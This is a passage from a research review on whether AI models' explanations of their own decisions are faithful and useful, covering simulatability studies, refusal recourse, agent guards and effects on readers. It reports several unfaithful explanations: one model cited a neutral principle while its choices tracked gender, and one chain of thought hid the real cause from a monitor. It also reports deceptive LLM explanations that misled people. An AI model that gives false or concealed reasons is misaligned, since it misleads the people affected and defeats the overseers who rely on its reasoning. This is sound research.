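A model can be bad at finding the exact point where its decision changes and still give a useful account of what it looks for. The best evidence comes from a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, which introduced the simulatability gain, the share of an observer's prediction errors that an explanation removes. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who might quit, incomes, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas. Five other language models acted as observers.

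Explanations from all 18 models helped observers. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and the observers' accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. The overall result held with different observers, with reworded prompts, and when observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but there was no such trend among the commercial models. The gain depended more on the subject, averaging 43% across models for diabetes and only 6% for traffic dilemmas.

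The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate was 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 8% for GPT-5.2, and 6% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these cases may be due to the randomness described earlier.

In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". An observer who believed this explanation would expect it to continue straight whoever was in the way. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. It sacrificed the men both times, which suggests that gender decided the matter rather than the neutral principle it cited. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the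 same question.

The researchers found little sign of concealed bias beyond this example, which looks like a case of it. On the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead observers when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had no effect. The researchers concluded that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts most relevant to the task. This average result doesn't rule out discrimination in a particular case, as the dilemma illustrates.

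People have gained less from self-explanations than these observers did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers read GPT-4's answers to general knowledge questions and predicted its answers to variations on them. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a simulatability gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference this small could be chance. The volunteers' accuracy rose for only five of the seven types of variation, although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent. Their confidence nevertheless rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

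The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when GPT-4 had stated a general criterion they could apply to the new question. Volunteers did badly when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not covered, or when a vivid detail distracted them. Because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer predicted that it would call police work dangerous.

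### When the obvious reason is wrong

Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted or expected. Their system, CHIVE, mainly uses prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. It runs each prompt 30 times, and an investigating model looks for something surprising in the responses. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what causes the behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B read code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of numbers the function could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model because the function does not use these inputs as a maximum and a minimum.

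In one study, researchers asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own surprising behaviour, then had five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predict whether a particular edit would change that behaviour. The observers did no better with the explanation than after reading only the conversation.

This contrasts with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used simple judgements about short records, while Karvonen and colleagues used open-ended conversations. CHIVE also searches for surprising behaviour, so it tends to select cases in which the obvious reason is wrong. If models explain themselves with general ideas about what usually matters, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, their explanations should fail in these cases. For example, blood sugar usually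 matters to a judgement about diabetes, but few people would guess that the name of an input caused a mistake in arithmetic.

Most refusals and suspensions probably have ordinary causes, which a model will often identify correctly when it explains its decision in an intervention notice. People are more likely to dispute the strange ones, and the model's explanations of those may be uninformative.

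Karvonen and colleagues also gave observers three tools that read a model's internal states, but none improved the predictions. One tool, a natural-language autoencoder, describes in words what a model is representing at a given point in a text. The researchers checked its output for 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. It often described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour in only three cases. The connection may not be present in those internal states, or current tools may be unable to find it. Either way, having access to the same states may not be enough for a model to report the connection.

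### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Mayne and colleagues' swap test, described earlier, similarly compared language models' explanations of their own decisions with explanations written by models from other families. The table shows how much each kind of explanation helped observers, averaged over the three best models in each family.

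| Model that made the decision | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that an outsider lacks. Part of the advantage could come from a chain of thought that only the deciding model had seen. But the Gemma models, which don't write a chain of thought, also had an advantage, though the smallest.

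The table also shows that outsiders' guesses gave observers about 90% of the benefit they got from self-explanations. Another capable model could therefore have provided most of what made a self-explanation useful, without any knowledge of the model that made the decision. Guessing may have been easier than usual here, since the researchers only used outside models that had reached the same answer, perhaps for similar reasons.

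Karvonen and colleagues looked for privileged self-knowledge in another way and found none. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of about 24,000 examples of how edits to a prompt did or did not change Qwen's behaviour. Then they repeated the experiment with examples of Llama's behaviour. A model with privileged self-knowledge should have learned to predict itself better than the other model could, but in both cases the other model did just as well.

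The two results don't directly contradict each other, because one study compared written explanations from untrained models and the other compared yes-or-no predictions after a lot of training. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their models may still have been learning the subject's general habits, in which case any inside knowledge might appear only with more data. They also note that earlier studies with planted hints disagreed. The evidence so far supports at most a small advantage, which doesn't appear on every test.

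Self-explanations can beat explanations from other models, but in the record-matching study described earlier, Teofili and colleagues found that computed explanations beat self-explanations. The two comparisons used different kinds of outside explanation. The other models read the case and the answer, then guessed at the reason. A computed method runs the deciding model again on altered cases and records the result, so it needs neither self-knowledge nor a good guess. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their observers do this, because running the edit would have given them the answer.

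Mayne and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that "external explanation methods cannot replicate" the advantage. They compared self-explanations only with other models' written guesses, not with methods that probe the deciding model. None of these studies used the same test on the same decisions to compare self-explanations, other models' guesses and computed explanations. The results are consistent with computed explanations ranking first and other models' guesses last, but that ranking is inferred from different tasks.

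### A useful explanation may not be faithful

An explanation can also be useful for reasons unrelated to how a model decided. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put six solved examples into a prompt and measured whether adding explanations helped a model answer new questions. On a test of recognising sarcasm, average accuracy was 59% without explanations, 56% with explanations the model had written itself, and 80% to 81% with explanations written by another model.

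In this study, the outsider's explanations were much better, but their purpose was to teach the model how to do a task, not to describe anyone's decision. The self-explanations didn't describe real decisions either. The researchers chose examples the model had got wrong, told it the right answer, and had it explain that answer. The study therefore doesn't show that another model can explain a decision better than the model that made it.

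The study also gives reason for caution about automatic faithfulness scores. Dhaini and colleagues applied two such tests to the self-explanations, and the tests gave conflicting results in about half of the cases. This is partly because one test produces a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the other test had passed three quarters, the results would have had to conflict for at least half of the explanations.

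In the other test, researchers rewrite the model's explanation to support a different answer, show it to the model in a new session, and count the original as faithful if the model switches to the new answer. This test has a deeper weakness because it measures how easily an explanation can persuade the model. A very suggestible model would pass every time, even if its original explanation had nothing to do with its decision.

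### Chains of thought without planted cues

Even a chain of thought, which comes before the answer, can give the wrong reason in ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 attempts, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30, although the show was just as popular. Much like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who favored the item at the right-hand end of a table, the model was influenced by position but gave a different reason.

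In another case, the chain of thought left out the reason without giving a false one. A user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B instead described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30 chains of thought, it planned the events of the story but wrote nothing about how it would portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 responses made the character peaceful. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request, and someone monitoring its reasoning would usually have seen no sign of this.

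Researchers don't know how common such cases are, because these two examples were hand-picked. Companies have also had trouble measuring the problem. Mayne and colleagues note that Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in 2025, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Karvonen and colleagues report that in the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to investigate questions such as whether it had recognised a test without saying so. Nobody knows the right answers to such questions, so it is hard to tell how far to trust the tools.

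A test on medical records or house prices also can't show how faithful a model's explanations would be if the model had an incentive to hide its reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave that question open.

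## Does acting on the stated reason work?

A stated reason can be true, and acting on it can still leave the decision unchanged. If two facts each rule out an application and the refusal letter names only one, an applicant who fixes that one will be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models explain refusals. The decisions in this study came from written rules, not from the models, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly which changes would have led to a different outcome.

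### The family with two problems

One test case is an application for public housing in the United States. The family has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home suitable to live in. Under Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rules, either fact alone disqualifies the family. Arunkumar gave the rules and the application to Gemma 4 12B, a small open model. The model's explanation cited the excess assets and the right regulation but did not mention the home.

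If the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse again, this time because of the home. The family could have dealt with both problems at once if it had known about them.

This explanation would pass a sufficiency test and fail a comprehensiveness test, as would the earlier notice that named only the new device when a new country was also enough for a suspension. But a developer couldn't learn from the failed test what the explanation had left out.

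### What an explanation has to cite

Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person still asks for the same thing. For example, a student who wants a particular grant doesn't get recourse by applying for a different one, so the choice of grant stays fixed. In symbols, an explanation is recourse-valid if

D(y) = allow for some case y that differs from x only in Δ

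Here x is the person's case, D is the decision, and Δ is the set of facts the explanation cites, except those that define the request.

Whether such a case y exists depends on how many independent reasons there were for the refusal. In this calculation, a reason is a smallest set of facts that, together with the request itself, forces a refusal whatever the other facts are. If the reasons are R₁, R₂, ..., Rₖ, the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

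Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i

In words, the cited facts must include at least one fact from every reason. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set.

If the cited facts include nothing from one of the reasons for a refusal, changing them leaves that reason intact, so the refusal stands. Conversely, if no change to the cited facts can reverse the refusal, the remaining facts must be enough to produce it, so they contain a complete reason that the explanation missed.

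For the family, R₁ = {assets} and R₂ = {home}. Gemma cited only the assets, so Δ = {assets} contains a fact from R₁ but none from R₂. Citing both facts would have made the explanation recourse-valid.

Giving one reason can be enough if all the reasons share a fact. Suppose one rule lets only team members edit private files, and another lets only team members edit archived files. If an outsider tries to edit a file that is both private and archived, there are two reasons to refuse, {not a member, private} and {not a member, archived}. An explanation that gives either reason in full is recourse-valid, because joining the team removes both.

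### How often a correct reason fails

Arunkumar turned seven sets of real rules into programs. Three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four control access to documents, code and computing resources. In six of the seven sets, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more independent reasons would stand no matter which single correct reason the person acted on. The exception was a set of access rules whose reasons share a fact about the user's role. These figures come from the rules alone and involve no language model. They count every possible combination of facts equally, so they don't show how common such refusals are among real applicants.

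For the main experiment, Arunkumar picked 420 refusals, half of them with several reasons, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. The standard prompt was to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model then listed the facts each explanation cited. Arunkumar did the same by hand for 200 explanations, and the two lists led to the same verdict on recourse 95% of the time.

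The study then tested whether checking that a reason is correct can also identify the explanations that give recourse. It measured this with AUROC, the probability that the check gives a higher score to a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A perfect check gets 1, and a coin toss gets 0.5.

Across all 20 models, 17,859 explanations gave at least one reason correctly and in full, but acting on 37% of these would still have left the person refused. For the 11 smallest models, a check of whether the explanation named a reason that had really applied scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason and 0.49 on refusals with several.

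When asked to rate how correct an explanation was, language models used as judges were also poor at identifying which explanations would work if acted on. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, GPT-6 Luna reached 0.97, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67, so a company would have to test its judge before relying on it.

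Checking for completeness comes closer to what the applicant needs but is still a different test. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) scores whether a justification covers all the required grounds for a decision, so it can mark a justification as incomplete even if every stated step is correct. In Arunkumar's study, 23% of the recourse-valid explanations were incomplete, because an explanation can include one fact from every reason without giving every reason in full.

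### Stronger models and better prompts

When a refusal had several reasons, the five commercial models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. Open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters did so in 44% to 97% of cases, and smaller ones in 23% to 70%. When four of the open models reasoned before answering, their rates rose from 40–77% to 89–99%.

All groups did worse as the number of independent reasons grew. The table shows the average share of explanations that gave recourse.

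| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models asked for every rule | Open models with reasoning | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row is based on only 34 refusals. On average, these applicants would have had to change at least 4.5 facts, so even an explanation that named two or three of their problems would usually have left out changes they needed to make. US credit notices usually give at most four reasons, which is fewer than the average number of changes these applicants needed.

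The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to name every rule or missing permission behind the refusal. This raised Gemma 3 12B's score from 23% to 84% and helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Commercial models had little room to improve and gained at most 5 percentage points. The explanations also became longer. Small models cited 4.6 facts on average instead of 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant. A full list of reasons can also help an attacker work out a company's access rules, although that is a weak argument for withholding reasons from someone applying for housing.

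In tests on three small models, prompting them to tell the person exactly what would need to change did not work; the results moved by between −6 and +2 percentage points. Giving the same models a complete list of reasons, calculated from the rules, raised their average to 95%. An agency that already uses software to apply its rules could calculate that list for every refusal, and the language model would only have to put it into words.

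Recourse validity is a lenient standard, because an explanation meets it if some change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation doesn't propose. Arunkumar therefore also had a language model extract the specific changes that explanations proposed, then reran the rules with those changes made. When asked what should change, the three small models gave advice that worked as written in only 17% to 21% of cases, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations were recourse-valid. In a separate test, 13 models wrote to the applicant with no length limit, and their advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

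Some people can't change the decision whatever they do. When Arunkumar treated facts such as immigration status and certain criminal records as fixed, 86% of the possible public-housing refusals with several reasons had no remedy. An honest notice would tell these applicants that nothing they could change would help. The study did not measure whether the models ever told applicants this.

### Three assumptions behind the advice

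Even an explanation that covers every reason may cite facts the person can't change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies assumptions that must hold for advice based on such explanations to help, including that the person can make the change, that making it doesn't alter the other facts in their file, and that the change will still count when they reapply.

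Acting on the stated reason often fails in credit scoring. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) trained models on three public lending datasets and checked which refused applicants could get approval by changing one input. Under a simple model for home-equity loans, 41% of refused applicants could do so, 37% needed to change two or more inputs together, and 22% could not get approval at all. The researchers then listed the four inputs with the largest contributions for each applicant, as a lender might in a notice. In 77% of the lists based on Shapley attribution and 93% of those based on LIME, none of the four inputs would have led to approval if changed alone.

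This test is stricter than Arunkumar's, which a list would also pass if changing several of its items together worked. But this test is lenient about difficulty, since it counts any change that is possible in principle.

Cheon and colleagues propose ranking inputs by responsiveness instead:

responsiveness = changes to this input that lead to approval / possible changes to this input

In their illustration, an applicant with three loans could reduce the number to two, one or zero. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the responsiveness is 2/3. The example also shows why a notice should state how much to change. One applicant in their lending data was using 99% of a credit limit, and the model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. A person who followed the advice "reduce your credit use" and paid off more than necessary could have been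 refused again.

Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the usual explanation from applicants who cannot change the outcome. That would prevent false hope, but the fact an applicant most needs to know may be one that nobody can change. Barocas and colleagues point out that advice about the easiest changes might hide how much a decision depended on a characteristic such as race, and the applicant would miss a reason to contest it.

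The second assumption fails because one action can change several facts. Imagine a lender that considers income and length of employment and tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more a year. She finds a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed and waited for a raise, the extra months in the job might have let her qualify with a smaller increase. A notice that mentions only income does not warn her that changing jobs is risky. For her to follow it safely, it would also have to state which facts she should keep the same.

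The third assumption is that the lender's model will stay the same, although lenders regularly retrain their models. Advice can even stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose model favours applicants who have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes people better programmers, whereas activity on GitHub is mostly a sign that someone already programs well, and free tools can fake it. If the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will inflate their numbers. Activity will then reveal little about skill, so the retrained model will give it less weight and reject them again.

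In König and colleagues' simulation based on college admissions data, acceptance among people who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after the model was updated. They made superficial changes easier than real ones, so the figure shows how bad the problem can get, not how bad it usually is. Advice limited to causes of the outcome, such as getting the degree, kept working in all their simulations. But to give such advice, an employer has to know the causes, and a scoring model can be accurate without revealing them.

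Good advice can also fail when people compete for a limited number of places. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) studies this setting, where the passing score can rise as more people improve their applications and try again.

Wachter and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual search, have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If a bank tells an applicant that €300 more a month would have been enough, it would have to approve her once she earns it, even if its model has since changed. This would protect people who spend months following the advice. The employer in the GitHub example would also have to honour faked activity, so it would have a strong incentive to recommend only changes that matter.

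### When the refused party is software

A software agent can act on a reason within seconds, so researchers can measure directly how much the reason helps. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard that checks each action of a customer-service agent against formal rules. When the guard blocked an action, one version reported only that the action had not been carried out, while the other named the violated rule and added a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

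With the rule and the hint, agents made 719 blocked attempts instead of 983. They later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, up from 5.5%. The low completion rates are partly a good sign, because many of these actions, such as changing another customer's order, should never go ahead. Agents completed 70.9% of whole tasks, up from 68.9%, but this increase could be due to chance.

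An agent that is told which rule blocked its action still has to find one the rules allow. *MENTOR* (2026) reports that agents without guidance repeat the blocked action or try other forbidden ones until they run out of attempts. Its guard suggests an exact action that the rules would allow. Sankar and colleagues tried something similar on records of past refusals. For 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, their program found a correction and proved that the rules would permit it. The agents never received these corrections, so the experiment doesn't show how many more tasks they would have completed with them.

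### Fixing an agent with one action

Operators, the companies that run AI agents, also act on explanations when they try to correct an agent's mistakes. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a language model's diagnosis of a failure leads to a correction that works.

The researchers built a simulated online shop in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and write to customers. Thirteen models each read the complete records of 62 failed runs. For each run, each model chose one step and a new action to replace the agent's action at that step. The researchers restored the shop to its exact state before that step, carried out the new action, and let the same agent finish the task without further help. They repeated this five times because the agent might behave differently each time.

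An agent might also succeed on a second try without any correction. The researchers therefore ran a control, which they call a placebo, by restoring the same state, repeating the agent's original action and letting it continue five times from there. The score is

causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the original action

In one run, the agent had paid compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete email. Grok 4.7 replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in five out of five attempts, compared with one out of five for the placebo, a score of +80 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then succeeded in none of five attempts, compared with three out of five with its original refund, a score of −60 points.

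When the researchers picked steps at random and changed nothing, the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo control, the researchers could have credited those successes to a useless diagnosis.

Grok 4.7 had the best average score, +51.3 points, but the sample is too small to establish that it is the best model. With 62 failures, each average is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One small model produced 41 of the failures, and all of them came from the same simulated shop. The four Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, which lowered the smallest one's score by about 15 points.

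A successful correction doesn't prove that the diagnosis was true. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a model can fix the run by making the agent read the policy or by entering the right amount. Both corrections count equally, although only the first addresses the original mistake. The agent also never sees the written diagnosis, so a model that gave a wrong diagnosis but happened to make a correction that worked would get full credit.

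Canale and Soulis then asked whether models that are good at diagnosing failures are also good at preventing them. Five models supervised runs step by step, without knowing which would fail. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The researchers added 25 successful runs to the 62 failures to see how often the supervisors interfered unnecessarily. Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the failed runs after they ended, and the table compares their diagnosis and prevention scores on those 62 runs.

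| Model | Diagnosis after the failure | Live intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis but had the lowest live score of the five supervisors. Its drop of 14.5 points was the only statistically significant difference in the table, so the study doesn't show that diagnostic skill and live performance usually differ. The fifth supervisor, the small open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored +43.5 live.

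Two patterns in the records may explain why GPT-6.1 Sol did worse. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read a document or an order instead of correcting the agent's next action. The other supervisors did this in 41% to 48% of theirs. GPT-6.1 Sol also tended to intervene earlier, which left the agent many more steps in which to make the same mistake. When it diagnosed a run after the failure, it could see where the mistake had happened and place its one correction there.

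## How do explanations affect the people who read them?

Most people who read a stated reason can't rerun the system to check it, so they have to decide whether to believe it. Explanations tend to make readers more willing to accept a decision, even when it is wrong. They help readers catch mistakes mainly when readers can easily check part of the explanation against what they already know. After reading an explanation, people affected by the decision can comply, appeal or give up, while operators such as doctors can overrule the system.

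### What people want reasons for

In late 2019, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues ran five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US (*A cold, technical decision-maker*, 2020). The researchers described imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and policing. Some were more accurate, while others offered explanations, appeals or human oversight.

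Participants often wanted an explanation so they could challenge a decision. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American said. Another pointed out that an explanation might also show someone they had no reason to appeal. Others wanted to know how to raise a credit score or write a better job application. Some Germans worried that if every employer used the same unexplained system, a rejected applicant could apply a thousand times without learning anything.

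Not everyone in the workshops wanted explanations. Some thought a driver photographed running a red light didn't need one. One American preferred the most accurate system, even if it gave no explanation, as long as people could appeal the result and discuss it with someone. The workshops show why people value explanations, but not how common each view is. The researchers also exaggerated some trade-offs to encourage discussion.

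### What users do after a removal

Reddit gives researchers an unusual chance to see how people respond to explanations, because moderators often post their reasons publicly and users' later posts are visible. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) used a sample of 32 million posts to link removal explanations to users' later behaviour. According to *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), the study found that users who received explanations tended to post better in that community afterwards.

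Qiu, of the UF Warrington College of Business, and a co-author found a similar pattern among about 10,000 users in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and got more upvotes, and the changes were larger for those who had received an explanation.

These are correlations, and moderators may explain removals mainly to users who seem willing to listen and might have improved anyway. Removal itself also affects behaviour. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) measured this effect in ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people debate their opinions. It compared users whose rule-breaking comments had just been removed with similar users whose comments had not yet been removed. Removal reduced later rule-breaking but caused no other improvement in behaviour. In a study that only compared users before and after an explained removal, this effect would look like an effect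 of the explanation.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They found the removals by searching for moderators' explanations, so they could compare different kinds of explanation but not explanations with silence. For each user, they estimated the probability of two unwelcome responses. One was self-censorship, or posting much less. A user whose posts fell from 19, counting the removed one, to 3 would get a probability of 50%. The other was resistance, which meant that moderators went on to remove an unusually large share of the user's posts. They defined compliance as the absence of both:

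P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

Users complied most and censored themselves least when the explanation came from a bot, and censored themselves most when it came from an account shared by the whole moderation team. Longer explanations and addressing the user directly were associated with less resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 such combinations of wording and circumstances, and 33 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

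These results don't prove that people respond better to software, because bots may enforce rules that are easier to follow. The measure of compliance also doesn't show whether the removal was right. If a moderator misreads a rule and the user then avoids a harmless subject, the user counts as compliant.

Users often think a removal was wrong. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed, and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate.

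### Are fewer appeals a good thing?

Researchers in Dublin tested explanations of a court ruling, where an unjustified decision could do much more harm. According to ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, 859 UK adults imagined losing a case in which the court had used AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

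| Average answer | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations had a clear effect, but people who received one still leaned slightly towards appealing. The researchers attributed 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to people feeling respected. Participants could not check whether the explanation was true, since the case was imaginary. A court could therefore gain the same trust with a respectful but false explanation.

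Whether fewer appeals are a benefit depends on which rulings people stop appealing. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings with the help of AI, and 100 of them are wrong. If 40% of people appeal, whether or not their ruling is correct, judges will review 40 of the wrong rulings. If explanations cut the rate to 30% for everyone, judges would review only 30 of them. But if explanations helped people recognise mistakes, judges could review 70 of the wrong rulings even though total appeals fell by the same amount, from 400 to 300. The averages from the Dublin study fit either possibility.

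Hopeless appeals cost people time and money, so there is good reason to discourage them. A faithful explanation can do that, as the American in the workshop suggested, but an unfaithful one can just as easily discourage a justified appeal. The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK at least conflicted with the phone company's refusal. A false but plausible account of a poor rating would have been consistent with the refusal and might have ended the dispute. A court that wants to know whether its explanations work should therefore count how many wrong rulings are corrected, not how many people appeal.

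Satisfaction surveys have a similar weakness, because people's ratings depend heavily on whether they got what they wanted. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer and co-authors varied the type of task, the transparency of the AI system and the outcome of its decisions about allocating resources. The outcome was the strongest predictor of how fair and trustworthy people found the system.

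### Empty and false reasons

A reason can persuade people without telling them anything. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), researchers asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier. When the favour was larger, only 24% agreed with or without that empty reason, compared with 42% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

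Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in software that recommended meals. Thirty people received no explanation, an empty one or a real one. Those who got the empty one reported about as much trust as those who got the real one, but the study was too small to establish that the two work equally well.

The Dublin study's control group got no explanation, so the other groups received both information and a gesture of respect. Adding a group given an explanation with no information in it, much like the placebo in Canale and Soulis's study, would have helped to separate the effects of the two.

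False reasons can be more persuasive than empty ones. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*. They showed 589 people news headlines that an AI system classified as true or false. A wrong classification misled people more when it came with a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations also persuaded people more than honest ones did, although people found them less credible when their arguments were logically invalid.

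The researchers had the language model write these explanations to deceive, whereas a model's unfaithful reason for refusing a loan may not be meant to. But a loan applicant is in a weaker position than a news reader, who can check a headline in other sources, because the applicant has nowhere to look up how the lender's model reached its decision.

### True explanations can hide mistakes

More accurate information about a model doesn't always help people challenge its decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, tested this with 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined applying for credit and chose whether to accept or challenge five decisions made by an algorithm. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers.

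Three of the five decisions were wrong refusals. In one, the algorithm recorded a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of their debt collection accounts. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000 and other relevant information. Belton and colleagues based the algorithm on real credit files and counted a refusal as wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment.

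They randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. A second group saw only the factors the algorithm considered, with the importance and direction of each. A third group saw these factors with their sources and averages, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The table shows the results, which could be off by a point because of rounding.

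| Result | All available data | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same, plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements across all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
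| Identified the algorithm's most important factor | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who saw the factors better understood what influenced the algorithm and felt more confident, but they were worse at noticing when its logic was bad. None of the explanations was false. People who saw the exact rule, the most precise description of the algorithm, did worst.

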